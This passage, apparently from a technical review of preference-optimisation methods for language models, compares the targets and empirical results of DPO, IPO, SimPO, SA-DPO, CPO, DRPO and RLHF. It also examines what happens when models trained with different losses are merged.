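Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by requiring every gap to exceed a margin, but a continuous model can meet that requirement only if it ranks any two responses the same way under every prompt. If its ranking of two responses differs between two prompts, the gap must pass through zero as one prompt gradually changes into the other. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin in the loss, as SimPO does. With the logistic loss and a margin γ, every misranked pair has a loss of at least log(1 + e^γ), so the share of misranked pairs is at most the average loss divided by that amount. At γ = 1, an average loss of 0.26 means the model misranks at most 20% of pairs.

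This bound is valid, but it does not solve the one-pair problem. If no model can move βh past 0.01, the lowest achievable loss with γ = 1 is 1.306. Dividing by log(1 + e) = 1.313 gives 99%, so the bound still allows a model to misrank almost every pair. The bound also doesn't need a margin, since by the same argument with γ = 0, every misranked pair has a loss of at least log 2. Adding a margin can change which model training finds, but it can't enable a model to tell two responses apart.

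A uniform margin has the further drawback of demanding a clear lead between near-synonyms. *Structure-aware DPO* (SA-DPO) scales the margin by how different the responses are:

−log σ(βh − τ · Δ(y₁,y₂)).

Δ could be one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning), and τ sets the overall size of the margin. SA-DPO is almost the same as DPO when the responses are paraphrases, but it inflates the log-odds as SimPO does when they are very different.

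If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, a uniform margin preserves the ranking, but SA-DPO may not. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0.49, 0.41 and 0, A means nearly the same as C, and B differs from C enough to have a margin of 1. If almost every comparison involves C, SA-DPO puts A ahead of C by 0.49 and B ahead of C by 0.73 instead of 0.41. B then ranks above A, although annotators prefer A and the policy could have expressed the true reward. SA-DPO therefore estimates a mixture of how much people prefer a response and how unusual it is.

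In practice, SA-DPO ranked held-out pairs somewhat more accurately than DPO and SimPO. For Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on pairs with similar responses was 71.6% for DPO, 72.2% for SimPO and 73.4% for SA-DPO. On the most ambiguous fifth of the pairs, accuracy was 59%, 65% and 70%, respectively. Mohri and Zhong also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had PairRM, a model that compares two responses, judge its answers to conversational prompts. SA-DPO won 58.5% of the comparisons with DPO. That is a real improvement, but because this test compared SA-DPO only with DPO, it cannot show whether adapting the margin to meaning helped or whether any margin would have worked as well.

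Another of their experiments is evidence against the explanation. They trained on 100 pairs of near-identical responses and found that DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 while SA-DPO reached 0.003. They attribute this to DPO enforcing a margin between synonyms, but DPO has no margin, and adding one can only raise the loss at a given gap. They report gaps of about 1.7 for DPO and 6.3 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO pushed near-synonyms further apart, although an adaptive margin is meant to do the opposite.

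Mohri and Zhong also argue that a limited model does better with a loss that rises steeply for pairs that miss the margin. On HH-RLHF with a margin of 1, they report final accuracies of 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for a cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − u)³. Human annotators disagree too often for 99.7% to be a plausible measure of anything but memorized votes. The cubic hinge also has a target of its own. Without the extra margin, its minimum for a single pair is at

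u = (√odds − 1)/(√odds + 1),

where the odds are η/(1 − η). That is 0.10 for a 60% preference, 0.50 for 90% and 0.82 for 99%. Choosing a loss for its steepness again changes what it estimates.

### When a separate reward model helps

RLHF can be limited by what its reward model or its policy can represent, while DPO trains only a policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out which method gives the better policy under each kind of limitation. They assume unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with response pairs sampled from the reference model, and they score policies by RLHF's objective with the true reward.

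| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The one-parameter example with equal counts belongs in the lower left cell. RLHF would score 2.15 and DPO scores 2.11, so a small gap remains even when the pairs come from the reference model. Shi and colleagues prove that *online DPO*, which collects new comparisons from the current policy during training, does not always close this gap.

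In the lower right cell, RLHF and DPO tie if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy. RLHF then learns the same reward that DPO learns implicitly, and the best policy for that reward is the one DPO finds. Online DPO can beat both because it fits the reward most closely on the responses the policy currently produces.

Shi and colleagues argue that, in practice, the policy usually has to represent a more complicated function than the reward model does. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token according to how well all the possible continuations would turn out, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. But developers often make the reward model much smaller than the policy. One early OpenAI system paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter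 policy.

The same difference affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, where the first token's reward depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reduce its squared error to the order of (k · log d)/n. DPO's implicit reward mixes in the value of the possible second tokens, which involves all the features, so no estimator can do better than the order of d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k · log d is about 69, while d is 1,000. These rates leave out constants and come from one purpose-built task, so they show that a large gap is possible but not how large it is for real models.

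Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when the researchers froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy and restricted the reward model to its last layers. Both results fit the table, though RLHF had an unusual advantage in the first test because it didn't have to learn the reward from comparisons.

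### Two chances to be right

A developer can also estimate how good each candidate policy is and choose the best, without inferring a reward from the policy. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this, measuring a policy by the probability that its response beats one from the reference model. This probability is IPO's objective when μ is the reference model.

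There are two obvious ways to estimate this probability. One is to train a preference model, ĝ, that predicts the vote on any pair, and apply it to the policy's responses. This fails if ĝ is wrong. The other is to reweight the recorded votes by w(y) = π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x), so that responses the policy favours count for more. This fails if π̂_ref is a poor estimate of the distribution that produced the responses, which is a real risk with public data. Xu and colleagues start from the preference model's answer and add the average of

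½ · (w(y₁) − w(y₂)) · (v − ĝ(y₁,y₂)),

where v is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, and the new policy produces A 90% of the time. The policy's true win rate is 62%. A preference model that predicts 50% for every pair gives an estimate of 50% on its own. With the correct reference model, the weights are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the correction averages 12 points, which raises the estimate to 62%. If instead ĝ is right but the developer believes that the reference model produces A 80% of the time, the weights are wrong, but they multiply prediction errors that average zero, so the estimate is still 62%. If both are wrong, the estimate is about 55%.

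An estimator with this property is *doubly robust*. Its bias is proportional to the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. DRPO, the resulting training method, maximizes the estimated win rate minus a KL penalty. Its guarantee is relative to the best policy in the class, so it holds even if the class leaves out the ideal policy. In the one-parameter example, B has the highest average win rate against any mix of opponents, so an accurate estimate would push the starting policy toward B even with the uneven data on which DPO went wrong.

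DRPO is robust for the win rate but not for the reward. Xu and colleagues also bound the shortfall in average reward under the Bradley–Terry model, but they assume that the policy class contains the policy with the highest reward. Without that assumption, maximizing the win rate can conflict with maximizing the average reward, as it did for the steady and erratic policies at the start.

Their experiments support the double robustness claim. On film reviews, where they could calculate the true win rate of 68.1%, they replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with one that had not been fine-tuned, or both. When both were wrong, the error barely fell as the number of comparisons grew past 800, and it was much larger than when either one was right. They then trained policies for summarization and dialogue and had GPT-4o-mini judge the outputs. In summarization, where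 the available reference model came from a different dataset, two versions of DRPO clearly beat DPO and RLHF. In dialogue, the version with a more general preference model did best, while the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of its comparisons with RLHF and was about level with DPO.

DRPO's weakness is that its weights can become very large. If a policy makes each token of a 100-token response 5% more likely than the reference model does, the weight for the whole response is 1.05^100, or about 130, and a few such responses can dominate the average. Xu and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable. The cap reintroduces bias whenever the preference model is wrong, so the further a policy moves from the reference model, the more DRPO depends on the preference model alone.

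## Do trained models rank responses as their losses intend?

A trained policy can rank a pair of responses by how much each one's probability has increased relative to the reference model, or by how probable each one is now. DPO and IPO set targets only for the first ranking, but the second determines what users see.

Suppose the reference model produces response A 1% of the time and response B 20% of the time, 75% of annotators prefer A, and β = 0.5. DPO's target for h is log(3)/0.5 ≈ 2.2, and meeting it multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by nine. Both policies below meet that target exactly.

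| | A | B | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| First policy | 9% | 20% | 71% |
| Second policy | 0.9% | 2% | 97.1% |

DPO's loss on the pair is the same for both policies. The first makes A nine times as likely as before but still produces B more than twice as often as A. The second makes both A and B less likely, and almost all of its output is text that nobody compared with either of them.

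Researchers call a fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*, and several groups have observed it in DPO training. A single gradient step can cause it. If u and v are the gradients of log π(A) and log π(B) with respect to the model's parameters, a step on this pair moves the parameters in the direction u − v. To a first approximation, log π(A) then changes in proportion to u·u − u·v, and log π(B) in proportion to u·v − v·v. If u·u = 1, v·v = 4 and u·v = 1.5, these changes are proportional to −0.5 and −2.5. The gap between log π(A) and log π(B) widens, so the loss falls even though A has become less likely.

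Lowering a preferred response's probability can be correct. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 4, the reference model produces each a third of the time, and β = 1. The optimal policy produces them 11%, 4% and 84% of the time. A is better than B but loses probability because C is better still. The danger, as with one-off labels, is that probability moves to responses outside the dataset. If the dataset also compared A and B with the other responses, the second policy would have a higher loss than the first unless annotators preferred those responses.

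### Ranking accuracy

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward is instead the share of pairs in which h is positive. In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reported ranking accuracies for 16 open models on six preference datasets. Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60%. Those models are now several generations old, but the arithmetic behind the result still applies.

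One dataset, the Alpaca Farm validation set, contains several human votes on each pair. The researchers used these votes to calculate the ideal accuracy, which is the ranking accuracy of a policy that minimizes DPO's loss perfectly. Such a policy meets DPO's target for h on every pair, so its accuracy is the share of pairs on which that target exceeds the rejected response's lead under the reference model. The table gives the median ideal accuracy over a range of β values. Its last two columns use average log-probability per token.

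| Model | Measured | Ideal | Measured, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length probably explains why the first column is below 50%. Annotators tend to choose longer responses, and each extra token lowers a response's total probability. When probability is measured per token, the models do slightly better than chance.

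The ideal figures are probably too high. Each pair has only a few votes, so many pairs look unanimous, and the researchers treated unanimous votes as preferences just short of 100%. At β = 0.1, a 99% preference multiplies the reference model's odds by about 10^20, which is enough to reverse almost any ranking. If a larger group would have split 80–20, the factor would be only about a million. The ideal policy also learns from these same votes, whereas the four models almost certainly learned from other data.

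A training experiment avoids the second problem. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked how the models ranked the responses in each training pair. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gaps on pairs already in the right order.

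To see why, let c be the rejected response's lead in log-probability under the reference model. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if h is at least c, or equivalently, its DPO loss on the pair is at most log(1 + e^(−βc)). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 to reverse a lead of 10, and to 0.007 to reverse a lead of 50. DPO can therefore reduce its average loss considerably while reversing very few rankings.

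IPO has a firmer limit. A policy with zero loss still ranks the rejected response higher if the reference model favored it by a log-probability gap above 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. The researchers suggest setting each pair's margin according to the reference model's gap. This would correct more rankings, but the trained policy's gaps would then depend on the reference model's mistakes as well as on annotators' preferences.

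### A disputed condition for DPO

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, regard the problem as a gap in DPO's derivation. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if RLHF's best policy gives the chosen response the higher probability in every pair. This requires the reference model's lead for the rejected response, c, to be smaller than the reward difference divided by β. Otherwise, a policy can reduce DPO's loss and still favour the rejected response. The first policy in the opening table does this, with c at 3.0 and the reward difference divided by β at 2.2.

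The condition correctly identifies when the best policy favours the rejected response, but DPO and RLHF can have the same optimum even when it fails. Replacing the reward difference with βh is valid whichever response the best policy favours, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. DPO and RLHF therefore share an optimum given unlimited data from Bradley–Terry annotators. When the condition fails, that optimum favours the rejected response, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model that also favours it.

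Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's tendency to increase h without limit, while RLHF stops at a finite gap. But that tendency is the problem of one-off labels, and it would have the opposite effect to the one they complain about, because a policy that kept increasing h on every pair would eventually rank every chosen response first. In practice, training stops long before then.

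They estimate that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This estimate depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The reward difference divided by β averaged 0.20, while the reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 47, so the estimate is little more than the share of pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. An average of 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that only 50.5% of annotators prefer the chosen response. If every reward difference were 2, an 88% preference, and the gaps were roughly normally distributed, the condition would fail for about 30% of pairs.

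Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin from βh inside DPO's loss:

γ · (1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected)).

The margin is larger for responses that the reference model rarely produces. As written, it is unusable for long responses, because a log-probability of −100 makes 1/π_ref about 10^43, so a practical version has to rescale the probabilities. The margin inflates the log-odds, as SimPO's does. Because it varies between pairs, it can also change the ranking of responses, as SA-DPO's can.

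CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, compared with 25.1% for DPO. Tuning can change the score by much more than that. In a separate test with a newer judge, CPO's score ranged from 26.3% to 34.0% as γ varied between 0.1 and 0.4. The evidence for CPO's advantage is stronger when the reference model is bad. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on rejected responses from 20% of the dataset, then trained it on the remaining pairs. CPO scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%. A margin can evidently help a model recover from a poor start, whether or not DPO's derivation contains a gap.

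### Training for win rate

Ranking more pairs correctly does not necessarily make a model's responses better. When the 2024 researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

To explain this, Zhang and Ranganath first argue that preference data alone can support only some form of win rate as an evaluation. They therefore want any improvement in a training objective to improve the win rate, and the best policy for the objective to have the highest possible win rate. Objectives that directly maximize a win rate meet both requirements. With a KL penalty, they meet a weaker version, in which an improvement must either raise the win rate or bring the policy closer to the reference model.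 RLHF and Nash learning belong to this group. RLHF qualifies because its average reward is an average of log-odds under the Bradley–Terry model.

DPO meets the second requirement in its KL-regularized form but does not meet the first requirement. One reason is that the policy may rarely produce the responses in a fixed dataset. The two policies in the opening table have the same loss on A and B, but their win rates could differ greatly, depending on the quality of their other responses.

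Fresh samples from the policy do not solve the problem. In one of Zhang and Ranganath's examples, 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and β = 1. The reference model produces A, B and C 10%, 50% and 40% of the time. One policy produces them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, and another 80%, 0.1% and 19.9%. The first has the lower DPO loss, but the second wins far more often against the reference model. (The stated preferences imply win rates of 51% and 78%, although the paper prints 54% and 67%.) The second policy cut B's probability so sharply that its implicit reward puts C far above B, and DPO penalizes that error heavily even though the policy rarely produces B. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using win rate instead of loss to decide when to stop DPO training.

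Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses meets neither requirement. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, the best policy for fine-tuning beats that model with probability

½ + 2 · (variance of the average win rate across responses).

This is 52.8% for the three earlier responses, which have average win rates of 0.626, 0.533 and 0.341, when they are sampled equally often. A policy that always produced the best response would win 62.6% of the time.

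These arguments favour RLHF over DPO and DPO over fine-tuning, but Zhang and Ranganath's experiments did not produce that order. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets and used a separate judge model to label the preferences and measure the results. RLHF did much worse than it would at its optimum, and replacing its learned reward model with the judge did not help.

They then tried 36 versions of the win-rate objective on each dataset, varying β, the function applied to η and the source of the preference estimates. No choice was consistently best. In 19 of the 72 runs, the trained model lost to its own starting point more often than it won. The final training loss predicted win rate much better than any of these choices did, so how well training optimized the objective mattered more than which version it used. A sound objective therefore doesn't guarantee a good model, and DPO's easier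 optimization can make up for its weaker connection to win rate.

### Losses under equal tuning

If optimization matters this much, a fair comparison of losses must tune each one. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* tunes eight. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on example answers, then trained it with each loss using at least six values of β and four learning rates. They moved ORPO's likelihood term into the fine-tuning stage, which leaves only the penalty and its log-odds target in ORPO's loss.

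The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, taken from the February 2025 version of the paper. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts in which a language model also judges the responses.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 21.5% |
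| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 13.5% |

A *pairwise* loss depends on the gap between the two responses' scores, while a *pointwise* loss raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's separately (Cal-DPO also includes a pairwise term). The four pairwise losses have different targets, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores are within 1.5 points of one another, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8. The pointwise losses clearly do worse. Tuning β mattered more than the choice among pairwise losses, since it alone raised ORPO's score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3.

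A possible reason is that ASFT and APO-Zero, which are pointwise losses, fit an absolute level for each response. ASFT applies a logistic loss to each response separately, so its minimum is where σ(score) equals the response's average win rate. APO-Zero has a threshold of one half, the same as KTO with equal weights. Pairwise losses ignore any amount common to both responses to a prompt, just as DPO ignores a constant added to every reward.

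The paper likewise attributes the difference to such prompt-specific biases, and supports this with controlled experiments and an analysis of real data. The two types scored about the same with a 3-billion-parameter model, and pairwise losses pulled ahead only at 8 billion, even though a larger model should have less trouble fitting the extra level. On an easier summarization task, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87%. The researchers conclude that the gap appears mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model. The 2026 version of the paper adds other model families and mathematics problems, and concludes that, after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse.

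*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with more losses and smaller models. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and no variant significantly outperformed the original. They estimate that the choice of loss changes performance by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the broader type of training and 50 for model size. They used a strict significance threshold of 0.0026 to allow for the many comparisons. With five runs each of DPO and a variant, the variant would have to win by roughly 2.7 times the standard deviation between runs to pass, so the result rules out large, reliable advantages but not small ones.

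Many papers publish score tables without tuning every loss, which can hide or create differences between the losses. *GAW-PO* (2026), which introduces a method that weights individual tokens, trains its IPO baseline with β = 0.1 because it uses that value for DPO. At equal β, IPO's target gap for a weak preference is a quarter of DPO's. IPO could therefore score low in such a table just because its β was too large.

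### What a score can show about a target

Benchmark win rates can show that a loss fails badly, as some pointwise losses do on harder tasks, but they cannot show which preference a working loss estimates. DPO and IPO are especially hard to distinguish by win rate because they rank responses in the same order, and tuning β removes much of the remaining difference between them.

A more direct test would measure h on pairs that many annotators have voted on. If the pairs share no responses, the ratio of the gap for a 99% preference to the gap for a 60% preference is 11 at DPO's minimum, 4.9 at IPO's, and 1 at the hinge loss's. These ratios do not depend on β, so tuning β would not remove the difference between the losses.

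Even this test works only if training goes far enough. Near h = 0, each loss pushes a pair's gap in proportion to η − ½, so if all pairs respond equally to training, the ratio starts at 4.9 for all three losses. A DPO model stopped early would therefore appear to estimate win rates.

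## What happens when models trained with different losses are merged?

Another way to compare losses is to train two copies of the same starting model with different losses, then merge them by combining their weights without further training. If the losses have made the copies' weights incompatible, the merged model should do worse than the two copies. Merging began as a way to get more out of existing models. *Model soups* (2022) averaged the weights of models fine-tuned with different settings, and the averaged model took no more compute to run than a single model. Most later work also merges models trained with the same loss, so there is much less evidence about merging models trained with different losses.

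### Combining weights

Write θ₀ for the starting model's weights and θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of two models trained from it. The first model's *weight change* is

d₁ = θ₁ − θ₀,

and d₂ is defined in the same way. *Linear interpolation* takes a weighted average of the two models:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

With λ = ½, this adds the average of the two weight changes, d₁ and d₂, to the starting model. That average is shorter than the mean of their lengths unless they point in the same direction. If they are equally long and at right angles, it is about 71% as long as either.

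*Spherical interpolation* moves along an arc instead, which preserves the length when the two changes are equally long:

θ = θ₀ + [sin(λΩ) · d₁ + sin((1 − λ)Ω) · d₂] / sin Ω,

where Ω is the angle between d₁ and d₂. With λ = ½, the result is the average weight change divided by cos(Ω/2). An equal spherical merge therefore moves in the same direction as an equal linear merge, but further: 15% further if the angle is 60 degrees and 41% further if it is 90 degrees.

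Averaging weights is safe when the loss stays low all along the straight line between the two models, a property that *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as central to whether merging works. The *loss barrier* measures how far the loss L rises above what the two endpoints would suggest. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) defines it as the largest value, over all λ from 0 to 1, of

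L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂)].

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of (w² − 1)². Models with w = 1 and w = −1 both have zero loss, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1.

An older definition, which *BUMP* (2026) takes from Frankle and colleagues, subtracts the plain mean of the two endpoint losses from the highest loss on the path. The two definitions agree when the endpoints have equal losses. If the endpoint losses are 2 and 6 and the loss changes linearly along the path, the first definition gives a barrier of 0 and the older one gives 2.

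### DPO, KTO and ORPO in a Polish model

In *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) merged models trained with DPO, KTO and ORPO, three losses with different targets. They started from PLLuM-12B-instruct, a 12-billion-parameter model for Polish, and trained it with each loss separately on more than 20,000 hand-annotated preference pairs. They used the same learning rate and batch size for all three losses, set β to 0.1 for DPO and KTO, kept KTO's two weights equal, and set ORPO's λ to 0.2.

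The test set had 181 prompts, each with a reference answer. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether a model's response was at least as good as the reference on seven dimensions: safety, factuality, linguistic correctness, conciseness, proactivity, wrongly refusing a request and wrongly accepting one. A model's score on each dimension is the share of prompts on which its response passed. Motyka and colleagues subtracted the two parents' average score from the merged model's score. They repeated every merge three times, with parents that had seen the training data in different orders.

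The table gives the mean change for equal merges. "Overall" is the average of all seven dimensions.

| Parents | Linear, overall | Linear, conciseness | Linear, proactivity | Spherical, overall | Spherical, proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO–DPO | −0.057 | −0.114 | −0.198 | +0.014 | +0.040 |
| DPO–KTO | −0.048 | −0.063 | −0.222 | −0.008 | −0.117 |
| ORPO–KTO | +0.001 | −0.017 | +0.068 | +0.016 | +0.126 |
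| ORPO–ORPO | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.043 | +0.008 | +0.080 |
| DPO–DPO | −0.011 | +0.015 | −0.080 | −0.016 | −0.093 |
| KTO–KTO | −0.006 | +0.001 | −0.013 | +0.007 | +0.018 |

No merge broke the model, but linearly merging DPO with either ORPO or KTO lowered scores below the parents' average, mostly on proactivity. A fall of 0.222 means that about 40 more of the 181 responses failed on that dimension than the parents' average. Leaving out proactivity and conciseness, the average changes were only −0.017 for ORPO–DPO and −0.010 for DPO–KTO. Safety hardly changed, and its largest fall in any equal merge was 0.015, or fewer than three prompts.

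Motyka and colleagues conclude that linearly merging models trained with different losses does no worse than merging models trained with the same loss. Their table supports this for ORPO–KTO but not for the two pairs that include DPO. They also observe that interpolating the weights often interpolates the scores, so a developer could use λ to choose a balance between two parent models. The falls in proactivity are exceptions, because a linearly interpolated score would equal the parents' average at λ = ½.

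The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the small differences are real. Merges of models trained with the same loss give a rough estimate of the noise, since their parents differ only in the order of the training data. Their overall scores change by −0.011 to +0.011 under linear merging and by −0.016 to +0.008 under spherical merging. The two drops of about 0.05 under linear merging are therefore probably real. Spherical merges of models trained with different losses change by −0.008 to +0.016, which could easily be noise, as could the reported overall advantage of spherical ORPO–KTO merges over both of their parents. Proactivity is noisier than the average score and fell by 0.080 even when both parents were DPO models.

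Comparing a merged model with its parents' average also doesn't show how it compares with each parent. If one parent scored 0.9 on proactivity and the other 0.4, a merged model that scored 0.45 would be 0.2 below their average but still above the weaker parent.

When Motyka and colleagues applied spherical merging to every weight, the merged models were unusable. The merges worked only after they switched to linear interpolation for the normalization weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer. They suggest that these weights are sensitive because they act directly on the main stream of information through the network. But training usually left the normalization weights unchanged, so the failure may instead have come from the spherical formula, which uses the angle between two weight changes and is undefined when both are zero.

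When the normalization weights were handled separately, spherical merging eliminated the overall performance drop for ORPO–DPO and most of it for DPO–KTO. It moved each of the other weight matrices in the same direction as linear merging did, but further. So at least part of the drop under linear merging came from moving the weights too little. Comparing merges that move the weights the same distance would better test whether the training losses conflict.

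### Paths between losses in mathematical reasoning

Motyka and colleagues measured scores at a few values of λ. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, instead followed a loss along the line between models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, through small add-on matrices in its attention layers, on solutions that a stronger model had written to about 40,000 mathematics problems. An automatic checker marked each solution right or wrong. They compared six losses:

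- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all the solutions;
- RFT, which keeps only the correct solutions;
- RIFT, which weights each solution by its reward;
- DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token;
- Offline GRPO, which weights a solution by how its reward compares with the average for the same problem;
- DPO, on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution.

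DPO is the only one of these losses that fits a preference between two responses. Nikolich and colleagues leave IPO, KTO and SimPO to future work.

SFT, RFT and RIFT produced almost the same weight change. The cosine between any two of them was about 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. The cosine with this group was about 0.74 for offline GRPO, about 0.55 for DFT and only about 0.06 for DPO. DPO's weight change was also 13 times shorter.

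To look for barriers, they placed the correct final answer to each GSM8K problem directly after the question and measured the average loss per token on that answer. Along the path from SFT to Offline GRPO, the loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93, and from Offline GRPO to RIFT it fell steadily to 2.25. They report no barrier on these paths or on those involving DFT. They do report a "sharp non-monotonic barrier" between RIFT and DPO, in the half of the path nearer DPO, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64.

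Those values do not show a barrier, because they only rise, and the last one, 8.64, is the loss of the DPO model itself. If the first two are the losses halfway and three quarters of the way from RIFT to DPO, a straight line between the endpoint losses would pass through 5.45 and 7.04 at those points. The path is then well below the line at the first point and 0.02 above it at the second. The older definition would give a barrier of 3.2, but only because the endpoint losses differ so much. It would also give 1.4 between SFT and Offline GRPO, which Nikolich and colleagues place in the same basin.

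Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is also unfair to DPO, because it scores how likely a model is to state the answer immediately, and the DPO model reasons at length first. On a harder set of competition problems, its correct solutions had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT. DPO therefore has the worst loss of the models on these paths, although it solved 93.5% of the GSM8K problems and the other five solved 87% to 88%. The loss may rise on the way to DPO only because the model becomes less likely to answer without reasoning first. Nikolich and colleagues argue that interpolation destroys the solution even after allowing for length, but they don't report the accuracy of any model between the endpoints, which would settle the question.

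The path is also harder to interpret because the weight changes differ in size. DPO barely moved from the starting model, partly because it used a learning rate ten times smaller and about 1,800 pairs, while the other methods used about 75,000 solutions. A line from RIFT to DPO is therefore close to a line from RIFT back to the starting model, so much of the path measures the effect of undoing RIFT's training. The starting model already solved 94% of the problems before any training. Such mismatches in size are common when the training methods differ. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) found that weight changes from supervised training were about 30 times larger than those from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and that this made standard merging methods unreliable.

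DPO's nearly perpendicular direction is not evidence of a barrier either. Nikolich and colleagues found no barrier between models trained with the same loss from two random seeds, even though the cosine between their weight changes was as low as 0.07.

### Merging DPO models and merging supervised ones

Other studies hold the loss fixed within each merge and vary the training data. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained one version of the multilingual model Aya 23 8B on safety data and another on general data. They merged the two and compared the result with a single model trained on a mixture of both. They ran the comparison once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO, in six languages, with GPT-4 as the judge.

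The table shows the merged model's advantage over the data mixture in percentage points. TIES merges models by keeping only the largest weight changes and dropping those whose sign differs from the majority. DARE-TIES randomly discards some of each model's weight changes before applying TIES.

| Merging method | Supervised, harm reduction | Supervised, win rate | DPO, harm reduction | DPO, win rate |
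|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −7.5 | +8.6 | −6.1 | +4.0 |
| Spherical | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.1 | +7.0 |
| TIES | −11.4 | +7.5 | +10.4 | −7.4 |
| DARE-TIES | −0.5 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +7.5 |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging works better for DPO models, because those merges improved both harm reduction and win rate on average. But merging supervised models raised win rate more, by an average of 6.0 points compared with 2.8 for DPO models. Most of DPO's safety advantage comes from one merging method, TIES, which favoured safety with the DPO models and general ability with the supervised ones. Without TIES, the average change in harm reduction was −0.6 for DPO models and −2.1 for supervised ones.

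The comparison with a data mixture also addresses a different question from the one Motyka and colleagues asked. Compared with the average of their two parent models, the supervised merges lost 0.8 points of harm reduction and gained 6.0 points of win rate, while the DPO merges gained 3.2 points of harm reduction and 0.9 points of win rate. These results don't clearly favor either kind of training for models that will be merged.

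Most of the gap between the linear and spherical rows probably arises because Aakanksha and colleagues varied the blend from layer to layer in their spherical merges but not in their linear ones. The spherical formula itself should make little difference, because they applied it to the full weights instead of the weight changes. Fine-tuning normally moves a model so little that the angle between two sets of full weights is tiny, which makes the formula almost linear.

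Merging the supervised models and then training the result with DPO cut harmful responses by 61.2% relative to the original model. Training each model with DPO before merging cut them by 57.8% but had a higher win rate, 78% compared with 74%.

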